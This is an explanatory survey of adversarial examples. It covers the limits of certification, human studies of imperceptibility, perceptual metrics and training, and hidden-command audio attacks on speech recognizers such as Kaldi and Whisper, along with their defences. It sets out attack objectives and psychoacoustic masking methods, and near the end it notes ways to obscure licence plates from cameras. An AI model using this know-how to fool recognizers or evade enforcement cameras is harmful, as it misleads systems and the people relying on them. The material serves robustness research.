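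Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give guarantees in other norms, and several later papers have extended smoothing in this way. The ImageNet results in the table all use Gaussian noise and hold only for the L2 norm.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only changes within its norm and radius. Cullen and colleagues point out that a rotation or shift of a picture is unlikely to fall within a certified radius, even when it is slight and a person would still recognize the content at once.

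Certified accuracy, like robust accuracy, applies to attacks that start from a randomly drawn picture. An attacker who could choose the picture would pick one without a certificate. At a radius of 0.5, even the best smoothed classifier leaves about three in ten ImageNet pictures without one. To get a guarantee for a new picture, a user has to run the certification procedure on it.

The procedure can be run without the true label, but it then shows only that the predicted label is stable. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns the same label to every input with probability 0.75. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify all its answers at a radius of 0.34, including the wrong ones. Published certified accuracies count only correct answers, but a deployed system has no true labels to check against.

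A picture that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. If the attacker has moved it far enough into the region of a wrong label, most of its noisy copies get that label too. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate can't show whether anyone has tampered with a picture. But if a picture has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker changed it by less than that, the original lies within the radius and would have received the same label. The user can't check how much the attacker changed the picture, because only the attacker has the original.

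Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certificates can help an attacker by revealing a region where searching for a different label is pointless. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This may slow an attacker who can only query the system, but one with a copy of the base classifier can compute the radius by running the same sampling procedure.

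## Human observers and the measurement of imperceptibility

Attacks, defences and certificates all use a norm in place of a human observer. For a real observer, "imperceptible" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

In a comparison test, a person looks at the original and the altered picture and says whether they differ. In a lone-image test, the person looks at a picture without the original and says whether it looks altered. In a naming test, the person says what the picture shows, and the alteration passes if the answer is still right.

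People can judge an altered image in three ways. In a comparison test, they see it beside the original and look for a difference. In a lone-image test, they see only the altered image and judge whether anything looks wrong. In a naming test, they say what it shows. In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, these test whether the perturbation is indistinguishable, whether the input is suspicious, and whether the content is preserved. A photograph of a cat with a red collar painted on fails the comparison test but passes the other two, while the same photograph tinted bright green passes only the naming test. An alteration that passes the comparison test also passes the other two, as long as the original looked ordinary and its content was clear.

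### What a norm misses

Take a picture of 224 × 224 pixels whose left half is black and whose right half is white, and consider three ways to change it:

- Shift the boundary one pixel to the right. This turns a column of 224 white pixels black, so 672 values change by 1 and the L2 norm is √672, or 25.9.
- Move every value 17 levels out of 255 towards grey. The L2 norm is 0.0667 × 388, or 25.9.
- Paint a white square of 15 × 15 pixels in the black half. This changes 675 values by 1, for an L2 norm of 26.0.

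The three L2 norms are nearly equal, and each is more than four times the largest L2 norm possible under the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. In a comparison test, most people would probably miss the shift, some would notice the fading, and everyone would notice the square. In a lone-image test, only the square would look out of place. The L-infinity norm doesn't reflect these differences either, since it is 1 for both the shift, which is the hardest change to see, and the square, which is the easiest.

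*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slightly shifted or rotated photograph can look almost the same as the original but be far from it in norm, and removing a few important edges can change what people see even when the norm of the change is small. People may therefore give a picture a different name after a small-norm change. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images of horses that looked like dogs, with changes within 8/255. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

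Researchers mostly adopted pixel norms without testing them on people. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of those 27 used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

### How large a change people notice

Sen and colleagues then measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time until the picture looked different. They could go back to the original at any point, so this was a comparison test. The experiment used ten kinds of perturbation, including two adversarial ones. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

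Different perturbations of the same picture become noticeable at different values of a norm, so people do not judge pictures by a norm. For the macaw, the median L2 norm at which participants noticed a change was 1,049 for a PGD perturbation and 4,402 when every pixel value moved towards grey by the same amount. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 255. For the cat, participants noticed a change to a small central box at 35 levels and a change to a much larger box at 12 levels.

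A further comparison rules out every pixel norm as a measure of imperceptibility. Two perturbations of the cat each changed the red value of 288 pixels by equal amounts, one at pixels scattered at random and the other around the eyes. Any pixel norm would give them the same size because it ignores where a change is. But participants noticed the scattered change at a median of 62 levels and the one around the eyes, where people tend to look, at a median of 37.

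The macaw result also casts doubt on the usual budget. An L2 norm of 1,049 on a 299 × 299 picture amounts to a typical change of about two levels per value, half the ImageNet budget of 4/255. Someone who can flip between the original and the altered picture may therefore notice an adversarial perturbation well within the limit that papers describe as imperceptible, although this is one picture and one attack. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector may not have the original. People shown only the altered picture would presumably overlook larger changes.

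None of the alternatives that Sen and colleagues tried matched the human data either, including SSIM and the distance between two pictures' internal representations in a deep network. The pixel 3-norm, which lies between L2 and L-infinity, came closest. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues also found that norms do not correlate with human judgement. They published a set of human ratings of attacked pictures and used it to evaluate fifteen possible replacements for the norms.

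### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

People with time to look almost always name an attacked photograph correctly, so any influence of the perturbation on them is hard to measure. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by showing pictures so briefly that people made mistakes even on clean ones. A short exposure also leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the image classifiers in the study lack.

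Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system, so the attack relied on transfer. Elsayed and colleagues computed each perturbation using ten networks together, some with an extra first layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture as the eye does. The perturbations had an L-infinity norm of 32 levels, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. They were visible, but a person with unlimited time would generally name the picture correctly.

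Each of the 38 participants chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each to interrupt further processing. There were four kinds of picture:

1. a clean photograph
2. a photograph with a perturbation towards the other label, such as a cat perturbed towards "dog"
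3. the same photograph with the perturbation turned upside down
4. a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of 40 levels towards one of the two labels

The upside-down version contains just as much noise, but the noise no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the aligned attacks succeeded on 57% to 89%.

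People also made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. Accuracy was lower with the upright version for 22 of 35 participants on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on the vegetables. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.66, so the average difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation.

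Some of these errors may occur because a perturbation of 32 levels that lines up with the picture can hide the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time, the error rate was still 13.5% with the aligned perturbation and 8.9% with the control. The aeroplane condition is better evidence that the perturbation pulls people towards a particular label, because hiding parts of an aeroplane would not obviously make it look more like a dog than a cat. Neither available answer was right in that condition, yet participants in all three groups chose the attacker's label more than half the time.

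The experiment does not show why people do better with more time. Feedback in the brain may make them robust, or, as Elsayed and colleagues also suggest, they may remain highly vulnerable to perturbations that cannot be found using networks without feedback.

### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues next reduced the perturbation to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels and removed the time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Since the photograph was the same, its visible content could not settle the answer. Three experiments compared different pairs, each with almost 400 participants recruited online:

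| Pair of pictures | Participants | Choices that matched the attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| perturbed to look more, or less, like its true class | 389 | 53% to 55% |
| perturbed towards a wrong class, or with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55% to 57% |
| perturbed towards one wrong class, or towards another | 389 | 55% to 57% |

Chance is 50%, and the percentages are averages over the four perturbation sizes. The bias grew with perturbation size but was measurable even at a size of 2 levels, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2.

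The first two comparisons have possible confounds. A perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, and an aligned perturbation is more noticeable than a mirrored one. The last comparison avoids both problems because participants answered two questions about the same kind of pair. For instance, they might see two versions of an omelette and pick the more cat-like one in one block of trials and the more truck-like one in another. A preference for the sharper or more distorted picture would produce the same choice both times, but the choices shifted with the question.

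These results cast doubt on the word "imperceptible", because people would have chosen each picture half the time if the two had been indistinguishable. People therefore pick up information from a perturbation of 2 levels, whether or not they are aware of it, although two pictures perturbed this way can differ from each other by up to 4 levels. People evidently respond slightly to some of the patterns behind adversarial examples, which Ilyas and colleagues described as patterns that networks use and people don't see.

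The results are much weaker evidence that people and networks share a vulnerability. At 2 levels, people's choices in the last comparison matched the attack 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to compute the attack. People can also choose the more cat-like of two omelette pictures without mistaking either for a cat. When participants had to classify a single attacked picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels, so these perturbations pass the naming test.

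The kind of network also affects people's choices. In a fifth experiment, 396 people compared 16-level perturbations from convolutional networks with those from vision transformers. They picked the transformer's version as more like the target class about 60% of the time. Transformer perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges. The blurring layer that Elsayed and colleagues had thought important made no reliably large difference.

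An earlier dispute shows that such experiments can overstate the agreement between people and machines. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can predict the labels machines give to adversarial images, including patterns that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. They attributed the agreement they did find to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. Many of those images were plainly artificial, so the dispute does not directly concern the small perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues used. However, participants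 in the Veerabadran study also had to choose from a limited set of answers, with two options and no "neither".

### LPIPS, a learned measure of similarity

If no pixel norm matches human perception, a network's internal responses may be a better guide. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm with LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, which Zhang and colleagues had introduced in 2018. The calculation runs as follows:

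1. Pass both pictures through the same trained image classifier and record the output of every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the list of channel values so that its L2 norm is 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long list, φ(x), and take the L2 distance between the two lists:

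$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

The original version also learns channel weights from human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out. The deeper layers respond to patterns that cover many pixels, so shifting the image slightly should change their responses much less than individual pixel values.

To check the measure, they showed online participants an original and an attacked picture for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. Participants called identical pairs "different" only 4.1% of the time. An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with the early image classifier AlexNet, correlated closely with how often people noticed the attack (r = 0.94). Even a network with random parameters gave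 a better correlation than the L2 norm.

Sen and colleagues rejected a deep-network distance, but they used a different standard from Laidlaw and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues compared averages over many pictures, while Sen and colleagues asked whether all just-noticeable changes to one picture are equally far from it. Both results can hold because a measure can rank whole attacks correctly and still be wrong about a particular change to a particular photograph.

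### Training against perceptual attacks

Perceptual adversarial training keeps the formula of ordinary adversarial training but limits the attacker by LPIPS distance. Finding the worst picture is harder than with a norm, because the limit is itself a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues adapted the Carlini-Wagner approach and maximized

$$\max_{i\ne y} Z_i(x') - Z_y(x') - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)$$

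The first part of the attack's objective is how far the highest-scoring wrong label leads the correct one. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that is zero while the image stays within the distance limit and grows once it goes beyond. The attack starts with a small λ and multiplies it by ten if the result is too far from the original. For training, a version that needs less computation raises λ during a single search.

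The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack changes the picture's colours. "All four" counts only pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under each of the four attacks listed before it. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 and the L2 budget is 1.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS attack |
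|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| perceptual, distance from the network in training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| perceptual, distance from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

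Perceptual training used none of the four attacks, yet it did at least as well against their combination as training on the worst of them, and it took a quarter of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that attacks people notice about equally often have similar LPIPS distances but very different norms, so a norm budget that covered them all would be too large to train with.

When the distance was computed with the network being trained, perceptual training beat training on the four attacks directly by only half a percentage point. Computing the distance with AlexNet gave a larger advantage but lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points. Results were stronger on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, where perceptual training kept 32.5% accuracy against five unseen attacks, compared with 12.3% for the best alternative. That comparison leaves out training on the worst of several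 attacks, which required too much computation.

The last column shows accuracy against an attacker who searches the whole LPIPS budget. The best network kept only 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The training improves resistance to known attacks, but nearly every randomly drawn image is still close, in LPIPS distance, to one that the network misclassifies.

### Attacks on the measure itself

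LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so it may also be vulnerable to attack. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible perturbations can often reverse which pictures a metric rates as alike, without changing people's opinions. If a defence relies on such a metric, an invisible change that the metric overestimates could fall outside the budget, and the classifier would never train against it. The classifier may also learn to ignore differences that matter to people if the metric underestimates a visible change.

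The paper answers that more accurate and more robust metrics would lead to stronger defences. Laidlaw and colleagues' study with people is somewhat reassuring, because it included pictures from attacks that exploit the LPIPS budget, and LPIPS still tracked what people noticed. But those attacks search for a classifier's errors, and an attacker who searched directly for pictures on which LPIPS and people disagree might do better. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* replaces the metric with people's preferences, collected during the search. It reports that the search needs only a few rounds, but someone who must attack millions of pictures to train a classifier could not ask people about each one.

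### Do robust classifiers categorize as people do?

If a classifier drew the boundaries between categories where people do, it could also agree with people without anyone having to define an invisible change. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether adversarial training has this effect. They studied four ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255 (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L). The classifiers' robust accuracies on a sample of 1,000 photographs ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

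The researchers paired the classifiers and generated images that the two labeled differently with high confidence, for example as "lion" and "race car". They used BigGAN, a pretrained image generator. An evolutionary search adjusted the generator's 128 noise inputs and the mix of the two classes, keeping the changes that raised both classifiers' confidence in their assigned labels. The search doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking cannot interfere with it. The researchers made three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered label pairs, for a total of 1,008.

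Sixty participants each judged 168 images, with no time limit, by choosing between the two labels and rating their confidence. Ten people saw each image. A participant's answer matched the majority of the other nine 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, depending on the set of images. The classifiers matched participants' answers on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed for them, and did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

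The classifiers' average agreement with people had to be near 50%, because the two classifiers being compared always disagreed and every answer matched exactly one of them. No classifier agreed with people clearly more often than its opponents did. But in simulations where people's choices followed one classifier's boundaries, that classifier agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time.

Seventeen other robust classifiers from RobustBench, which played no part in making the images, give a fairer estimate of the general gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This comparison still favours people somewhat, because the search looked for images on which robust networks disagree. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can run the same search against an individual person.

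The images are new pictures rather than slightly perturbed photographs, so the disagreements do not contradict the classifiers' robust accuracies. But an attacker who does not have to start from a given image could use such pictures, including ones that people recognize consistently.

Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more with people, but all 17 came from the top of the leaderboard, so the comparison covers a narrow range. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people saw images that an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one classified differently. People tended to agree with the adversarially trained network.

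## Speech recognition and changes hidden by louder sound

No pixel norm predicts what people see, and learned measures such as LPIPS do so only on average. Researchers have a more direct rule for sound because they have measured how a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. Music compression already relies on these measurements, and an attacker can use them in place of a norm.

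### From a waveform to a transcript

A digital recording of speech is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, that trace the sound wave. A speech recognizer turns this list into text. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, which does this in three stages:

1. It divides the recording into 50 frames per second and computes how much energy each frame has at different frequencies.
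2. For each frame, a neural network gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol.
3. A decoder searches for the most probable text. It turns a row of symbols into text by merging repeats and then deleting blanks, so "aab--b", with dashes for blanks, becomes "abb".

Many rows of symbols give the same text, because a speaker can hold a sound for more or fewer frames. The probability of a text t is the total probability of all the rows π that reduce to it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that total:

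$$L(x,t) = -\log \sum_{\pi \to t}\;\prod_i p_i(\pi_i)$$

Here pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to symbol πᵢ in frame i. The attacker can compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the waveform, so the gradient-based search used on images also works on audio.

An untargeted error is often useless to an attacker. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a recognizer that transcribes "test sentence" as "test sentense". They therefore chose a different target sentence for each attack and counted a success only if the transcript matched it exactly, which requires the attacker to control the output across the whole recording rather than a single label.

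### Any sentence, at 31 decibels below the speech

The attack on DeepSpeech minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot L(x+\delta,\,t) \quad\text{with}\quad 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|} \le \tau$$

τ limits the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, measured in decibels relative to the loudest point of the recording. Each time the search succeeds, the attacker lowers τ and continues.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from a public test set, chose ten wrong sentences at random for each, and made the recognizer transcribe each recording as all ten. The average distortion was −31 decibels, so the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the recording's peak. For 95% of the attacks, the distortion was between −45 and −15 decibels, or 0.6% and 18%. Making the recognizer transcribe nothing required less than −45 decibels of distortion, while making it transcribe classical music as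 a sentence required −20. The fast gradient sign method could cause misspellings but could not produce a chosen sentence, because moving the input in a straight line soon stopped reducing the loss.

The perturbation had to be about 10 decibels louder for the attack to survive added random noise, and about 15 decibels louder for it to survive MP3 compression. None of the attacks worked when a microphone picked up the sound from a loudspeaker.

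The changes were also audible. A peak of 2.8% is close to the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 3.1% of the colour range. But a limit on the peak lets the attacker add faint noise throughout the recording, including the pauses, where no speech covers it.

### Computing what a listener cannot hear

A loud tone raises the hearing threshold, the level a sound must reach to be heard, at nearby frequencies. This effect is called masking. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, illustrate it with a 60-decibel tone at 1,000 hertz, which hides quieter sounds around that frequency but does not affect hearing at distant frequencies. MP3 compression saves space by discarding detail below the threshold, whereas an attacker can add sound there.

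Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, compute the threshold as follows:

1. Divide the recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second and find the energy at each frequency.
2. Pick out the maskers, which are peaks that are audible on their own and louder than anything else close to them in frequency.
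3. Give each masker a threshold that falls away on both sides of its frequency.
4. Combine these thresholds with the quietest level that people can hear in silence.

The result, θₓ(k), is the highest level an added sound can have at frequency k in that window without being heard. It depends only on the original recording, so the attacker computes it once.

Qin and colleagues turn the threshold into a penalty. If p_δ(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k, in decibels, and K is the number of frequencies, they minimize

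$$L(x+\delta,\,t) + \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max\big(p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\big)$$

summed over the windows. A perturbation below the threshold everywhere adds no penalty, however large its norm. Minimizing both terms from the start proved difficult, so they first find a small perturbation that produces the sentence and then drop the limit on its norm and add the penalty. They raise α while the attack works and lower it when it fails.

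Schönherr and colleagues use the threshold to scale each gradient step instead. At every time and frequency, they compute how many decibels are left before the change becomes audible. The step shrinks with this margin and is zero where no margin is left. A tolerance λ allows the change to exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels. They tested the method on Kaldi, a widely used recognizer that combines a neural network with an older statistical model.

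The table gives results for speech after 500 steps. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference text, so it can exceed 100%. The reference here is the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means a successful attack. The last column gives the paper's measure of audible noise, which is the average amount by which the change exceeds the threshold.

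| Tolerance λ | Word error rate against the attacker's sentence | Audible noise |
|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

Hiding the change therefore makes the attack harder. Even with no tolerance, some noise exceeds the threshold, because a change at one frequency spills over into its neighbours. But when allowed up to 5,000 search steps, the attack produced the exact sentence in at least 91 of 100 trials at every tolerance tested, for both speech and music. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses the same approach, applying a masking threshold with tolerances of 0 to 40 decibels to attacks on networks that clean up noisy speech.

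### What listeners heard

In an audio version of the naming test, Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to write down what they heard in original and attacked recordings. The attack passed, since the word error rates were almost the same, at 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody understood any of the hidden commands. In a second test, people compared each attacked recording with the original and rated its quality. The 27 people whose ratings counted preferred the masked attacks to those without a threshold, but usually rated the original highest.

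Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, removed three who failed attention checks, and ran three listening tests with headphones. Every attack made Lingvo, a neural speech recognizer, output the chosen sentence.

| Recording | Heard noise in it alone | Picked the original as more natural | Said it differed from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | – | 15% |
| Attack with a peak limit | 66% | 82% | 76% |
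| Attack with masking | 23% | 66% | 24% |

Listeners did not find the masked attacks significantly noisier than the originals when they heard each recording alone. When people heard an attack alongside its original, they could sometimes tell the two apart, since 66% is above the 50% expected from guessing, and the 24% who heard a difference is above the 15% who heard one between identical recordings. Masking reduces the noise far more than a peak limit does, but calling the attacks "inaudible" is still slightly too strong. Hearing a recording alone is probably the most realistic test, since listeners rarely have the original.

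These tests used randomly drawn recordings, but Schönherr and colleagues point out that an attacker can often choose the recording as well as the sentence. They found that attacks hidden in music produced less audible noise than those hidden in speech.

### Playing the sound in a room

A microphone in a room picks up the sound from the loudspeaker and its echoes from the walls. The room's impulse response h describes the strength and delay of each echo, and the recorded sound is

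$$x_h(n) = \sum_m x(m)\,h(n-m)$$

The attacker seldom knows h exactly, but can average the loss over many simulated rooms of different sizes and echo lengths, as they can against randomized image defences.

Qin and colleagues did this with 1,000 simulated rooms and tested on 100 others. Their earlier masked attacks never worked in these rooms. Attacks designed to withstand echoes, without the masking penalty, produced the exact target sentence 63% of the time, but every listener heard noise in them. Adding the penalty reduced success to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for clean recordings. The figure for clean recordings had been 19% in the first study, and Qin and colleagues think these recordings sounded cleaner here because the attacks were so noisy. When people compared the masked version with the original, 71% said the two differed.

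A room strengthens or weakens each frequency of the speech and the perturbation by about the same factor, so a change that was masked in the file should stay roughly hidden when it is played aloud. But a single perturbation that has to produce the same sentence in every room is harder to hide, because it has to be louder.

Those rooms were simulated, but in *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) played attacks on Kaldi in real rooms, using 20 recordings per setting and playing each five times. In a room with short echoes, 5 of the 20 produced the exact sentence, but the perturbation was on average only 7.6 decibels quieter than the speech. With hearing thresholds, the gap widened to 11.5 decibels, but none of the 20 worked. When the simulated echoes were longer, two worked even with the thresholds, at a gap of 5.5 decibels. Schönherr and colleagues assume an attacker who prepares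 many recordings and uses the best, so a low average success rate is little protection.

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, ran a small test on a newer recognizer, Wav2Vec2. An attacked recording made without a masking penalty never produced the exact target sentence in ten playbacks. Surprisingly, a recording made with a weak penalty produced it in four of ten. The penalty may not be the cause, because the search for the second recording ran for 11.5 hours instead of one. People still heard the perturbation as noise, and Protopopov stopped before reaching full masking because the computing time grew too quickly.

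### Whisper: robust to noise but not to attacks

OpenAI trained Whisper, a recognizer released in 2022, on about 680,000 hours of speech, and it is unusually robust to background noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it is also robust to attacks, comparing it with a recognizer from the SpeechBrain toolkit trained on far less data. The attacks were untargeted, so the word error rate here is measured against what the speaker said, and a high rate means the attack succeeded.

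| Recognizer | Parameters | Clean | Random noise as strong as the speech | Attack 40 dB below the speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

The small Whisper model makes far fewer errors than SpeechBrain in random noise but about as many under attack. An attack did as much damage to the largest model as random noise with an L2 norm 100 times larger. Larger models make fewer errors in both conditions, but an error rate of 34% is still too high for usable subtitles.

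Targeted attacks also worked on most recordings, although Olivier and Raj tried only 17. The success rate ranged from 53% to 100% across the Whisper models, and the larger multilingual ones required louder perturbations. Whisper's language detector was also vulnerable. When a perturbation 45 decibels below the speech made the medium model mistake Armenian or Lithuanian for another language, the word error rate exceeded 100%.

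Some later attacks add the same short sound to different recordings instead of hiding a change inside a particular one. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) discusses a sound that makes Whisper end its transcript too early, whatever the speaker says. According to *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025), making such a sound quieter barely weakens attacks that aim to silence the model, but does weaken attacks meant to work only on some inputs.

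### Defences and the attacks used to test them

Olivier and Raj briefly tried randomized smoothing on the base model. The smoothing reduced the error rate under the 40-decibel attack from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised the rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

Another option is to compress the sound before transcribing it. Neural codecs are networks that encode a recording as entries from learned codebooks and rebuild the sound from those entries, which may discard the perturbation. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three of these codecs with Whisper base. With no defence, a weak PGD attack raised the word error rate from 5.25% to 38.46%. The codecs lowered it to between 8.94% and 11.07%, while MP3 left it above 19%. An intermediate number of codebooks seemed best, because too few garbled the speech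 and too many preserved the perturbation.

But that attack did not account for the codec. The codec chooses the nearest codebook entry, and that step has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding caused the same problem in 2018. The standard remedy, treating the codec as the identity on the backward pass, gave a weak attack. Prescott and colleagues then replaced the choice of a single entry with an average weighted towards the nearest ones, and the advantage of an intermediate setting largely disappeared.

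Adversarial training looks stronger in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a June 2026 preprint by Liao, Zhang and colleagues. The table gives word error rates for Whisper small on English speech. AudioPure cleans the sound with a diffusion model.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 6.17% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 8.38% |
| VMI-FGSM, designed to transfer | 78.84% | 30.29% | 42.38% |
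| Universal muting sound | 99.52% | 6.11% | 6.80% |
| Change to speech features | 75.43% | 71.26% | 70.86% |

Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the undefended model, so the low figures show resistance to transferred perturbations only.

The last attack, their own, uses one network to convert the recording into a description of its speech sounds, alters that description slightly, and uses a second network to rebuild the audio. The result differs from the original throughout, so no limit on changes to the waveform describes the attack well, and the defences barely reduce its effect. Rebuilding the audio without trying to cause errors gave a word error rate of only 6.6%, so the damage comes from the alteration.

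Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and attacked recordings to be indistinguishable, and found no obvious distortion in 92% of the attacked recordings heard alone. Liao and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers heard differences between identical recordings, which makes the first figure hard to compare with Qin and colleagues' 76%. In a preliminary indoor test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the attack raised the word error rate from 7.45% to 78.23%. The test didn't measure what people in the room could hear. It also counted any wrong words, which are much easier to cause than the transcription of a chosen sentence.

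## The 2018 critique: who faces these constraints, and what an average score shows

Someone who hides a command in a recording can usually choose the recording, and the listeners have no original to compare it with. In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues made the same point about attackers in general. They looked for a real system whose attacker has to start from a randomly drawn input and keep the change invisible, and found none. They also objected to the standard practice of scoring classifiers by their average performance, because a classifier can do well on average and still fail every time against an attacker who picks the input.

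### Looking for an attacker who must be invisible

Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons should be able to name at least one real system that fits those rules. They found plausible examples for the four looser sets of permitted actions, but none for indistinguishable perturbations.

Illegal streaming comes fairly close. A pirate rebroadcasts a pay-per-view boxing match on a platform that uses a classifier to recognize copyrighted video. The pirate can't start from a different video, because the audience wants to see this match. But the viewers also want the stream to stay up, so they will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border. Real pirates make changes this obvious, and some film a television screen. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person can also make visible changes, as long as the victim remains recognizable.

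Perhaps the most common example in defence papers is a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly so that self-driving cars fail to recognize it. But an attacker who wants a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

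A driver who alters a licence plate to fool traffic cameras has a better reason to be subtle, because the police may stop the car and look at the plate. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can challenge it in court. The driver would do better with mud, a retractable cover or a clear spray that overexposes the plate, since these also keep a human reviewer from reading it in the photographs.

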